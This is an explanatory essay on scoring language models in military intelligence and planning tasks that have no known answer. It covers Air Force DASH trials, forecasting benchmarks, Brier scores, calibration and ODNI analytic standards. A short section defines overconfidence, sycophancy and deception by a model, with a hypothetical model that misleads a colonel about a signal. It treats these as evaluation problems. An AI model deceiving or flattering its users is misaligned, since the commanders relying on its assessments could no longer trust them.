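# Scoring language models on intelligence and planning tasks that have no known right answer

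## Why realistic intelligence and planning tasks seldom have a known answer

Armed forces and intelligence services have begun testing language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, on tasks such as judging what an adversary intends and drafting military plans. According to *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning for such models, the US Defense Department has moved from studying generative AI to piloting it, while how to evaluate it remains an open question. The usual test compares a system's answers with an answer key, but realistic intelligence and planning tasks seldom have one. A US Air Force trial from autumn 2025 is a good example of what replaces the key.

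The trial was the third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH-3). Six companies and one in-house Air Force team brought software to Las Vegas to generate courses of action. A course of action is a candidate plan that a staff puts before a commander, setting out which aircraft go, by which route, with what support and in what order. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports 97% "viability and tactical validity" for the best tool and 48% for the human planners. The humans typically took about 19 minutes, while the software took less than one.

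Colonel John Ohlund, whose office led the trial, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Most of the planners had trained for air operations, and the organisers gave them an hour for problems well outside that field, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel or gathering intelligence on an anomalous electromagnetic signal. One airman had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers deliberately put everyone under time pressure and replaced the classified networks and performance data that the planners knew with unclassified approximations. Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people forgot or misremembered parts of it when time ran short. The company behind the 97% tool had reworked the whole package beforehand, normalising the data, adjusting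 the spreadsheets and translating the narrative text so that its software could process it.

The two percentages are also different kinds of figure, because the 97% is the score of the best tool alone. Henley doesn't give the other six teams' scores or say how many plans either percentage is based on. The top score out of seven tends to overstate how good that tool is, because the ranking depends partly on luck.

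Humans compared better with the software in DASH-2, held in July 2025, which had the narrower task of choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. Major General Robert Claude told reporters, in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds while the human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but that not all of the software's plans were viable. The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) rated the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". One company's recommendations were valid about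 70% of the time, and Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that a single fix to the algorithm would have lifted the figure above 90%. The change from parity in this trial to a twofold lead in the next does not establish a trend, because the task, the tools and the conditions all changed in between.

### Who judged the plans

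There is little public information about what "viable and tactically valid" meant in DASH-3. Henley names neither the judges nor the criteria, and Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. The public text of the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), which invited companies to take part, lists "correctness" and "completeness" among the things to assess but defines neither. It refers bidders to accompanying documents for the details of the experiment, and those documents may well contain written criteria.

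The nearest hints about how the DASH-3 plans were judged come from elsewhere in the series. In the first trial, an "assessment team" compared battle managers working unaided with battle managers using the new tools on similar scenarios (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). The squadron that hosts the trials analyses the results, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*. Ohlund said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that his team had briefed the companies on the outputs it expected. At a follow-up in May 2026, the operators acted as "expert evaluators", but their job was to give feedback to developers (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). None of these accounts covers how many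 people judged the DASH-3 plans, whether they knew which plans came from software, or how often they agreed with one another.

They also do not identify the 97% tool as a language model. In *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting Attack From 10 Minutes to 10 Seconds* (Osborn, 2026), Ohlund lists large language models among the techniques used in the 2025 series, and a colleague also credits plain coding. Raft, a software company, advertises that its entry in the first trial used language models, but the Air Force has not named the companies in DASH-3. The result is therefore evidence about planning software in general and perhaps not about language models, though it would be equally hard to score either way.

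The difficulty concerns ground truth, the established right answer against which an evaluator can score an output. Some parts of a plan have one. For example, cloud degrades an infrared sensor and an aircraft carries only so much fuel, so a plan that ignores these facts is wrong regardless of who scores it. But there is no established answer to whether the plan would have worked against a real enemy, because it was never used against one. Based on the public record, the 97% figure is best read as the share of plans that someone inspected and passed.

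Expert adjudication means scoring an output by the judgment of qualified people instead of against a known answer, but those people need not read every output. In DASH-2, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour. At one minute per solution, a single judge would have needed more than 100 hours to review one company's output. The judges may have scored only a sample, a program may have applied their rules, or a simulator may have done the scoring. *MA-Bench* cites an earlier planning system, COA-GPT, whose developers scored its plans by the results of simulated engagements and did not score whether they followed military doctrine, though a plan could pass one of those tests and fail the other.

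Judges also have to decide what a system should have known. DefenseScoop reports that in some of the trials, the software made inaccurate decisions because the Air Force had not supplied any weather variables. Those decisions may have been sound given the data it had, but they were wrong by the standards of people who consider the weather without being told to. An evaluator has to choose between these two standards before calculating any percentage.

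Some researchers describe agreement with experts as if it were truth. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of military decision-making, tests how well language models judge whether decisions comply with the laws of war. Given checklists from legal experts, the models averaged 88.9% "accuracy" on 27 scenarios. This figure measures agreement with the experts' consensus, which the paper calls "human expert ground truth", so an error that the experts shared would count as a correct answer. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), on an AI coach for dental hygiene, is more careful. Its goal is for the model's verdicts to resemble an expert's, and it warns that the expert is not guaranteed to be right.

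Speed is much easier to measure because it only takes a clock, which may be why the Air Force reports it first. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund described the May 2026 follow-up while the analysis was still under way. He could already point to faster decisions, and one captain said his team now finished five or six taskings in the time one used to take. The article gives no validity percentage.

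### Five ways an answer can be missing

DASH-3 tested the generation of courses of action, which Breaking Defense counts as one of 13 steps to an executable plan. Evaluators who want a test closer to real work use a mission thread, a chain of operational tasks that runs from incoming reports to a decision. The May 2026 trial partly did this by joining three functions: recommending possible actions against a target, matching capabilities to those actions, and building the plan. A chain is harder to mark than a single step because a tool can do its own step well using wrong output from an earlier one. For example, if the first tool mistakes a fishing boat for a warship, the last can still produce a flawless plan for attacking it.

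Most mission threads also contain estimative statements, which are judgments about something uncertain, past, present or future, in an intelligence product. "The signal probably comes from a hostile jammer" is one, and the plan that follows will be only as good as that sentence. For estimative statements and courses of action alike, the right answer can be missing in five ways:

- Nobody ever observes it. Analysts judge that a foreign leader was bluffing in a crisis, and he dies without having told anyone what he intended.
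- It becomes known only later. An assessment written this year gives a 70% chance that a rival's new missile will enter service within five years.
- Acting on the assessment changes it. Analysts warn of a raid on a port, the navy reinforces the port, and the raid never comes (a self-negating prediction).
- It belongs to a plan that nobody chose. The commander attacks from the north, and how the southern approach would have gone stays unknown.
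- No single right answer exists. One plan reaches the target sooner and another puts fewer crews at risk, and two competent commanders choose differently.

Waiting helps only if the answer eventually arrives, and for most plans it would not, even in a war. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying of the software that "many COAs are explored, but only some are executed" (COAs are courses of action). A staff that receives ten plans and carries out one learns at most how that one went, and the result also depends on the enemy's mistakes and on luck. The judges' scores for the other nine are never tested. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley's account of a later trial, Ohlund says the Air Force's experiments now also confront operators with ambiguous problems and with decisions "when there is no perfect answer".

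### Overconfidence, sycophancy and deception

Counting valid plans doesn't measure how a system presents its answers. A system can draft sound plans and still misstate its confidence, give in to the user, or mislead them.

Overconfidence means stating more certainty than the evidence or the record of past judgments supports. A model that assigns 90% probability to each of a hundred separate statements is overconfident if only 60 prove true, and an evaluator needs those outcomes to find out. The confidence measure in the DASH-3 solicitation was how confident the human operator felt in the solution that human and machine had reached together, which measures trust rather than overconfidence. Henley reports that trust grew during the trial and quotes a lieutenant who came to rely on the tools as a starting point, although some of their outputs were only "about 80% solutions". The operators' feelings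 cannot show whether the tools deserved that trust.

Sycophancy is moving towards a user's view by more than that view justifies as evidence. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to a signal coming from a hostile jammer, and a colonel objects that it looks like a fishing boat's radar. If colonels raise this objection twice as often when there is no jammer as when there is one, the odds should fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 82%. A model that drops to 30% has moved much too far. But this calculation depends on knowing how much more often colonels object when there is no jammer, which in practice nobody has measured. Without that ratio, an evaluator who sees the model move can't tell how far it should have moved.

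A model deceives when it makes a misleading statement that its other behaviour indicates it does not believe. It would be suspected of deception if it assured the colonel that the signal was harmless but routed every aircraft around the signal's source when he asked for a flight plan. "Belief" here means a steady pattern in what the model does across many requests, whether or not the model has an inner life. A false statement is not enough to show deception, because the model may be mistaken. Ohlund's remark that his team saw no hallucinations in DASH-3, meaning incorrect or irrelevant outputs, is therefore little evidence for or against deception.

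| Failing | What to compare the output with | What an evaluator lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Outcomes of many statements made with the same certainty | The outcomes, or enough of them |
| Sycophancy | The change of view that the user's opinion warrants | An agreed value for that opinion as evidence |
| Deception | The model's own belief | Any direct reading of that belief |

Researchers hold three views on what to score when ground truth is missing. The first is that evaluators should collect judgments now and score them against outcomes as these come in. The second is that qualified people should grade the reasoning on its use of evidence, the alternatives it considers, and how well the argument supports the conclusion. The third is that evaluators should compare a model's answers with one another or with those of other raters. Researchers who hold these views differ on what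 disagreement among experts means, whether well-graded analysis is more often right, and whether anyone can reconstruct an outcome that never occurred.

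## Scoring assessments against outcomes once they are known

The case for collecting judgments now and scoring them later predates language models. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) makes it for human analysts, observing that the US intelligence agencies have never systematically measured how often their estimates prove right. The agencies review how analysts produce reports and hold post-mortems on conspicuous failures, such as the estimates of Iraq's weapons programmes, but neither practice yields an overall accuracy rate. Legislators and the public therefore judge the agencies by a few memorable misses. After the Arab Spring of 2011, for example, Congress held hearings on why the agencies had not foreseen it, and the agencies had no scored record of their other forecasts for the region to compare with that failure.

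Sherman Kent, who chaired the US Board of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, doubted that anyone could produce a record of how accurate intelligence estimates had been. Friedman and Zeckhauser quote him as calling the question of accuracy "almost impossible to answer", at least to an outsider's satisfaction. They reply that the main objections are conceptual, not technical, and that most of these stop being persuasive once an evaluator looks at many estimates together.

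A set of probabilistic estimates can be scored even though a single estimate can't simply be called right or wrong. If an analyst gives a coup a 70% chance and no coup follows, she may have judged badly or had bad luck. Over a hundred such estimates the luck largely evens out, and about 70 of the events should have happened if she judged well. The questions can all differ, because scoring is a way to measure the analyst. This answers critics who object that every intelligence question is unique, so nobody can rerun the situation to find the true odds. If the same question came up repeatedly, an agency could rely on past frequencies and wouldn't need an analyst's judgment.

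The objection that scoring takes too much work is weaker still. Abbot Smith, another intelligence official, thought that scoring nearly twenty years of national estimates would mean reviewing at least 25,000 judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that four people could have kept up by each checking one judgment a day. With weekends and holidays off, it would have taken five or six people, which is still a very small staff.

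Friedman and Zeckhauser also argue that analysts could go on writing as they do now. Many reports already open with a list of key judgments. The analyst would copy these into a database with a probability and a date. On that date, someone would enter a 1 if the event had happened and a 0 if it had not. The judgments would have to be worded precisely, though. "Assad will likely be deposed soon" can't be scored, because two reasonable people may disagree about whether an exile two years later counts. Replacing "soon" with "by 31 December 2015" removes that ambiguity. Friedman and Zeckhauser concede that some statements, such as those about a leader's mindset, can rarely be verified even afterwards. They propose scoring the rest, much as baseball teams measure batting well but fielding badly.

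Scoring assessments against known outcomes seems to refute the claim that scoring is impossible. How much of an analyst's or a model's work can be scored this way depends on how the scoring works.

### The Brier score, calibration and discrimination

The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives an event a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

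The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose the analyst believes an event is 70% likely. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, it worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. No other number gives her a better expected score than the probability she believes, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

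The score depends on two skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the share of statements that prove true at each probability. Discrimination is how well the forecaster separates statements that prove true from those that don't. Suppose three forecasters assess the same ten statements, five of which turn out to be true. The first says 50% every time. The second says 90% for five statements, of which four are true, and 10% for the other five, of which one is true. The third divides the statements the same way but says 80% and 20%.

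| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |

Calibration error here is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the rate at which the events happened. For the second forecaster, it is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. Discrimination is the average squared difference between the rate at which events happened in each group of forecasts and the overall rate of 50%, which gives (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09. The Brier score equals the variance of the outcomes (here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) minus discrimination plus calibration error.

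The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless, while the second is overconfident by ten percentage points across the board. That overconfidence adds only 0.01 to the Brier score, and sorting the statements better would lower the score by far more. A ranking by Brier score will therefore mostly reflect discrimination, so an evaluator who wants to know about overconfidence has to check calibration separately.

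Scores from different sets of questions are also hard to compare, because a forecaster with easier questions can score better without being more skilled. The best possible forecaster of coin flips averages 0.25. The best possible forecaster of whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace gives a probability of one in 13 every time and averages about 0.071 (Friedman and Zeckhauser print 0.077, which is one in 13 itself).

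Intelligence reports usually express probability in words, and someone has to turn these into numbers before calculating a score. US estimates have used a seven-term scale from "remote" to "almost certainly". If the terms divide the range from 0 to 100% evenly, each covers about 14 points, and "likely" stands for about 65%. A meta-analysis of 20 studies, which Friedman and Zeckhauser cite, found that people take "likely" to mean slightly more, about 69% on average. Another method is to have several raters write down the number they think each phrase implies and average the results. An evaluator can also keep the words and compare how often "likely" and "very likely" events happen, though this is less precise. A language model can give a number itself, but the evaluator should then check that it agrees with the wording of the report, since the wording is what a commander will read.

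### What scored judgments show about human analysts

A Canadian intelligence unit has done much of what Friedman and Zeckhauser ask for. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from reports that the unit wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. Each forecast included a numerical probability, such as "very unlikely [1/10]" for either of two countries deciding to launch an offensive war within six months. Subject experts then tracked what happened.

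The mean Brier score was 0.074, made up of 0.240 for the variance of the outcomes, minus 0.182 for discrimination, plus 0.016 for calibration error. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 13 percentage points by Mandel and Barnes's measure. Most of this error was underconfidence, meaning that the probabilities were too close to 50%. The underconfidence was greater on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers, which suggests professional caution.

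These good results come from the forecasts that the researchers could score. In about 20% of the numeric forecasts, the event was too loosely defined for a clear verdict, and roughly 16% of forecasts used words like "could" or "might" instead of a number. When Mandel and Barnes assigned partial outcomes (0.25, 0.5 or 0.75) to the ambiguous cases, they got a Brier score of 0.090. When they instead treated the vague words as forecasts of 50%, they got 0.097. Both scores are still good, but the second check is less demanding than it looks, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. It shows how the excluded forecasts would affect the average, but not how well the analysts judged those cases.

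The problem was larger in the follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), which covered 3,622 forecasts written with verbal probabilities. The researchers could code only 2,013 of them (56%). These forecasts again showed good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence. The study also tested whether the analysts had merely picked easy topics, and found that they did as well on the reports' key judgments as on the rest. But this comparison covers only forecasts precise enough to code. If analysts use vague language when they feel they don't understand a topic well enough, the worst judgments will be among the 1,609 that the researchers could not code.

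Deciding on an outcome takes judgment too, even in mathematics, where one would expect a clear answer. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had a model estimate its chances of solving each of 100 mathematical conjectures and then attempt them. It had to exclude two conjectures because the model's answers exploited conditions missing from the wording, and three more because they did not state a clear true-or-false question. Such problems will be more common with forecasts like "Group Y's influence will grow". An evaluator who scores by outcomes therefore still needs some expert judgment, although deciding whether a ceasefire took place is usually much easier than deciding whether a plan is sound.

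A much larger study found the opposite bias, overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, all attending advanced courses at four defence colleges. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, for a total of 63,130 judgments. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time according to the article's introduction (57% in its discussion of the calibration curve). When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

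Participants' average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The statements they rated likelier were true more often, but overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. They were also more prone to believe false statements than to reject true ones. Claims they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, an error of 22 percentage points, compared with 33 at the high end of the scale. Overconfidence was fairly easy to reduce. A randomly selected group that spent two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and nearly all of the improvement came from more cautious answers.

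### Whether the bias carries over to questions without answers

Most of the statements in the survey concerned present facts, which Friedman could check at once. He suggests that such quick surveys reveal biases that also affect forecasts in ordinary language, which can take months or years to score. If so, an evaluator could quiz a language model on a few hundred answerable questions in an afternoon and use the result to correct the model's confidence on a question that will never have an answer.

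The survey gives this some support. About 2,500 of the judgments were forecasts that Friedman scored later, and the officials were even more overconfident on those. Some groups answered in words instead of numbers, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. Friedman cautions that the forecasts may have been harder than the factual questions, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference. All of these questions eventually had answers, so the survey shows that overconfidence carried over from one kind of answerable question to another, among people answering quickly and from intuition.

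The Canadian record is the best evidence against going further. Friedman advises officials to treat a claim that feels likely as closer to 60% than to 90%. Mandel and Barnes found that the Canadian forecasts needed the opposite correction, and that scores improved most when 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%. They chose this correction using the same forecasts that it improved, so the gain on new ones might be smaller. A reader who discounted the confidence of the Canadian reports because of the survey would have made good forecasts worse. The two groups differed in profession, the time they took and the institutions around them, and nobody knows which of these differences reversed the bias.

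The evidence on language models is also mixed. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a model on forecasting questions also improved its calibration on standard tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning, so calibration on these tasks must have some causes in common. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) tested how well models classify reports of violent events in neighbouring Cameroon and Nigeria. Correcting the models' probabilities afterwards reduced their error by an average of 27% for Cameroon but 17% for Nigeria. Since the correction reduced error more in one country than in the other on the same task, an evaluator can't assume that it will work equally well on a trivia quiz and an estimate of an adversary's intentions.

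I would treat a model's calibration on answerable questions as a warning sign, not a correction factor. If a model is badly overconfident about checkable facts, all its assessments deserve suspicion, but good calibration on those facts is only related to what the commander needs to know and doesn't measure it directly.

### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose a model says 90% and is in fact right 80% of the time. With ten resolved judgments, the evaluator expects nine hits from a well-calibrated model and eight from this one, and a difference of one hit could easily be chance. With 85, a well-calibrated model should get about 76 or 77 right, and 95% of the time it will land between about 71 and 82. A model whose real rate is 80% will average 68. It will fall below the lower limit about four times out of five, which is what statisticians mean by a test with 80% power. The standard calculation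 is

n ≈ [(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 85

where 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5% and 0.84 sets the power at 80%.

The number of judgments needed depends heavily on the size of the gap between the stated probability and the share of statements that prove true. An evaluator would need over 300 judgments to tell 90% from 85%, but about a dozen would usually reveal overconfidence as large as that in Friedman's survey. Only judgments made at 90% count. If a model gives that probability to one statement in five, an evaluator needs 425 resolved statements to get 85 such judgments. The judgments also have to be roughly independent. Fifty forecasts about one war may all depend on whether a single ceasefire holds, in which case they provide little more information than a handful would.

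A human analyst may need years to build up a record of assessments that can be scored against known outcomes. A language model can answer several hundred questions in a day, so the main delay is waiting for the outcomes.

### Live forecasting tests of language models

Several groups now question language models before the answers exist, because a model's training data may describe the outcomes of past events. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) deals with the same problem by questioning models about a war that began after their training ended.

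The best-known live test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A program generates the others from regularly updated data, including conflict event counts and economic and financial series. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with a search for recent information. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

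"Indistinguishable" means the test found no clear difference, which is weaker than showing that the two are equal. The Forecasting Research Institute also notes that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to compare people and machines on different questions, with a statistical adjustment for difficulty. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment adds that many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where quick access to data helps more than judgment does. It also argues that, with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually win by chance. Good Judgment's business is superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result, but both points are reasonable.

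Tournament results agree with ForecastBench's. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, calls such successes "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests and finds that the systems are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

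All of these rankings reward accuracy, and as the ten-statement example showed, a forecaster can rank well on accuracy while being noticeably overconfident. Fewer studies report calibration. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports it for Prophet Arena, a live test on prediction-market questions. It uses the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies after sorting the forecasts into bins. Strong models had an error of 0.05 (five percentage points) or less, while weaker ones ranged from 0.06 to 0.2. All the models were better calibrated than the market prices used as a baseline, and their order differed when ranked by accuracy, calibration or profit.

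*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) collected forecasts of football matches 24 hours before kick-off and found no consistent bias towards over- or underconfidence. But the calibration curves use the average of seven models' probabilities, and averaging tends to pull extreme forecasts towards the middle, so a single model could be more overconfident than the average. Forecasts were more accurate when the models' general statements of confidence were higher. The result a model considered most likely occurred 49.8% of the time in the least confident group of forecasts and 73.1% of the time in the most confident group.

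The most detailed calibration figures for the newest models come from a replay of recent events, not a live test. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked agents 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, after the models' training cutoffs, and restricted their searches to what was public before that date. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate, but their calibration errors were 0.058 and 0.110 respectively. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), better forecasters also tended to be better calibrated. The two findings are compatible if accuracy is a fair guide to calibration when comparing strong models with weak ones, but a poor guide when the models are similar in strength.

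Some of the calibration error in such a test is noise. If a perfectly calibrated model spread 287 forecasts evenly over the ten bins that Wang and colleagues use, chance alone would give it an error of about 0.06. GPT-6 Astra's figure is therefore consistent with excellent calibration, and Claude Opus 5.5's probably reflects real miscalibration. The measure doesn't show whether the stated probabilities were too high or too low. To detect overconfidence, an evaluator needs the calibration curve or a signed measure like the one Mandel and Barnes used.

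Together, the results suggest that the better models are at least moderately well calibrated on public questions that resolve within weeks or months. They don't support the idea that language models are always overconfident forecasters, though a particular model could still be overconfident.

### Which questions resolve, and when

These tests include only questions that someone can settle from public information fairly soon. Scoring against outcomes addresses one of the five ways an answer can be missing, which is when the answer arrives late. It doesn't help with a dead leader's intentions or a plan the commander rejected, and it may count a warning as a false alarm if the warning prompts a successful defence.

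Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI systems now equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and examines how far that success extends to other kinds. A staff choosing between plans needs conditional forecasts, such as the chance of losing an aircraft if it takes the northern route. The article reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the article thought that models still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions, but expected gradual improvement. Researchers have even less evidence on forecasts decades ahead, because few can wait that long to score them.

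Performance also varies by subject. Wang and colleagues found that access to search results improved accuracy overall but helped little or did harm on geopolitical questions. They suggest that coverage of open political situations is largely commentary and competing predictions. GPT-6 Astra and the related GPT-6 Sol also declined to answer some questions, mostly political ones, and the researchers scored each model only on the questions it answered. A high average across all subjects can therefore be least informative about geopolitics, the subject intelligence analysts care about most.

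Friedman and Zeckhauser reasonably reply that one should measure what one can. Hospitals record survival rates even though they can't measure every aspect of care. But a good survival rate doesn't show that a hospital's staff are kind, and a good record on elections and oil prices doesn't show that a model can read an adversary's intentions. A sensible report breaks scores down by subject, time horizon and type of question, and includes the share of the model's statements that nobody could score.

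A second difficulty is that a model may no longer be in use when its forecasts resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) estimated that a reliable estimate takes around 50 days of predictions. GPT-5, for example, first took part in the round of 31 August 2025 and was due on the leaderboard on 20 October. That delay is tolerable, but the questions were chosen partly because they resolve quickly. A model that forecasts that a rival's missile will enter service within five years will be out of date, probably by several generations, when the forecast resolves. Replaying past events shortens the wait but has its own problems.

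Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that people also compare hospitals and sports teams, even though their staff come and go. This reasoning applies less well to models, since a new version can replace every copy of the old one at once. Changing the search tools or instructions can also alter calibration while the model stays the same. In the test by Wang and colleagues, access to search improved calibration for seven of eight models and worsened it for the eighth. A record therefore describes a particular version in a particular set-up, and an evaluator should store both with each forecast.

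Late outcomes are still worth collecting because they show which subjects and time horizons models have handled badly before, and developers can use them to train or recalibrate later models. But a service that applies last year's correction to this year's model assumes that the bias has carried over, just as it would if it used quiz results to correct an intelligence estimate. It can check this assumption with a new set of short-range questions. About 85 resolved judgments given a 90% probability would usually reveal a ten-percentage-point error.

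## Having experts grade the reasoning

A grader can judge the reasoning behind an assessment without knowing how events turned out. She can mark a report the day the analyst finishes it, even if the answer will come in five years or never. Grading can therefore apply to all five kinds of missing answer, not just late ones.

The outcome of a single judgment is also a poor guide to its quality. Suppose two analysts each give a coup a 70% chance. One compared several sources and considered why the plotters might back down, while the other repeated a rumour. They will get the same Brier score whatever happens, but a grader who reads both reports can tell them apart and show the second analyst what to fix. Grading is fairer, too, to warnings that help prevent the event they predict. An outcome score would count such a warning as a false alarm, but a grader can give credit for the evidence behind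 it.

In 2021 IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, asked researchers how to measure the quality of reasoning in analytic reports. It wanted measures that would work for reports with or without forecasts, including where ground truth "may never be known". IARPA considered a report good if it addressed all the key evidence for and against its judgments, evaluated that evidence properly and drew appropriate inferences from it. IARPA was less interested in artificial problems that come with all the relevant information, although measures are easiest to test on those. It also asked how a method would distinguish good reasoning from good writing. This matters even more for language models, which write fluently whether or not their analysis is sound.

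### The US analytic standards and their rating scale

The United States already grades its human analysts' reports. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, trace the practice to two failures, the 9/11 attacks and the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. In 2004 Congress passed a law that called for an official to monitor the quality of analysis across the agencies. That job went to the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which set out its criteria in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later technical amendments. Analysis must be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources, and it must meet nine standards of tradecraft:

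1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods.
2. Express and explain the uncertainty of major judgments.
3. Separate intelligence information from assumptions and judgments.
4. Analyse alternatives.
5. Show relevance to the customer and address implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain how judgments have changed since earlier reports, or that they haven't.
8. Make accurate judgments.
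9. Use visual information where appropriate.

According to the National Intelligence University (2024), ODNI grades a sample of each agency's reports on a four-point scale for each standard, and the standards are also used to guide and train analysts. The scale does not appear to be public. The fullest public description is in *The ODNI Rating Scale* by van Gelder (2019), who took part in IARPA-funded research on the scale. He describes a 26-page document, last revised in November 2015. Two raters mark each report and agree on the marks, and a third checks the result. For eight of the standards, the marks run from Poor (0) through Fair and Good to Excellent (3), and the raters add written comments.

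For the second standard, a rater can check the wording against prescribed terms, such as "likely" for 55–80% and "very likely" for 80–95%. Analysts also have to explain the sources of their uncertainty, and they may not combine a likelihood and a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in one sentence. The directive did not define confidence levels, so agencies use the term inconsistently, according to the National Intelligence University. A rater can check whether a report explains its uncertainty but can't tell whether an estimate of 70% was right.

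The eighth standard, accuracy, has its own levels: Unclear, Conditioned and Unconditioned. These seem to describe how plainly a report states its judgments rather than whether the judgments proved true. Under the directive, analysts should make the most accurate judgments they can from the available information, and state the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome clearly enough for someone to check later. Friedman and Zeckhauser's scoring needs judgments worded this precisely, but the standard doesn't include such scoring.

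For their experiments with the scale, Marcoci and colleagues gave 0 points for an unclear judgment, 2 for a conditioned one and 3 for an unconditioned one. If the labels mean what they appear to mean, an analyst could gain a point by dropping a justified condition, so this scoring could reward overconfidence.

The rating scale has no rule for combining the marks into an overall score, and the choice of rule can change the result greatly. Marcoci and colleagues left out the standard on earlier reports and first added up the other eight marks, for a maximum of 24. They also tried a rule with five overall levels, each of which requires a minimum mark on every standard. Suppose a report is Excellent on everything except alternatives, where it is only Fair. Adding gives it 22 out of 24, but the rule puts it in the lowest level, because every higher level requires at least a Good on alternatives.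 Neither result is obviously right, since adding lets good charts make up for a failure to consider other explanations, while the rule lets that one failure outweigh every other mark.

Raters in a study by van Gelder's group felt the scale encouraged box-ticking. A tired rater may check that a report has a section on alternatives without asking whether they are the right ones. Grading properly can take as much thought as writing the report, because the rater has to work out which alternatives the analyst should have considered. Van Gelder suggests it may be quicker to start from full marks and deduct points for specific problems. Box-ticking is probably a greater danger with language models, since anyone can put the nine standards in a model's instructions and get a report with a section for each.

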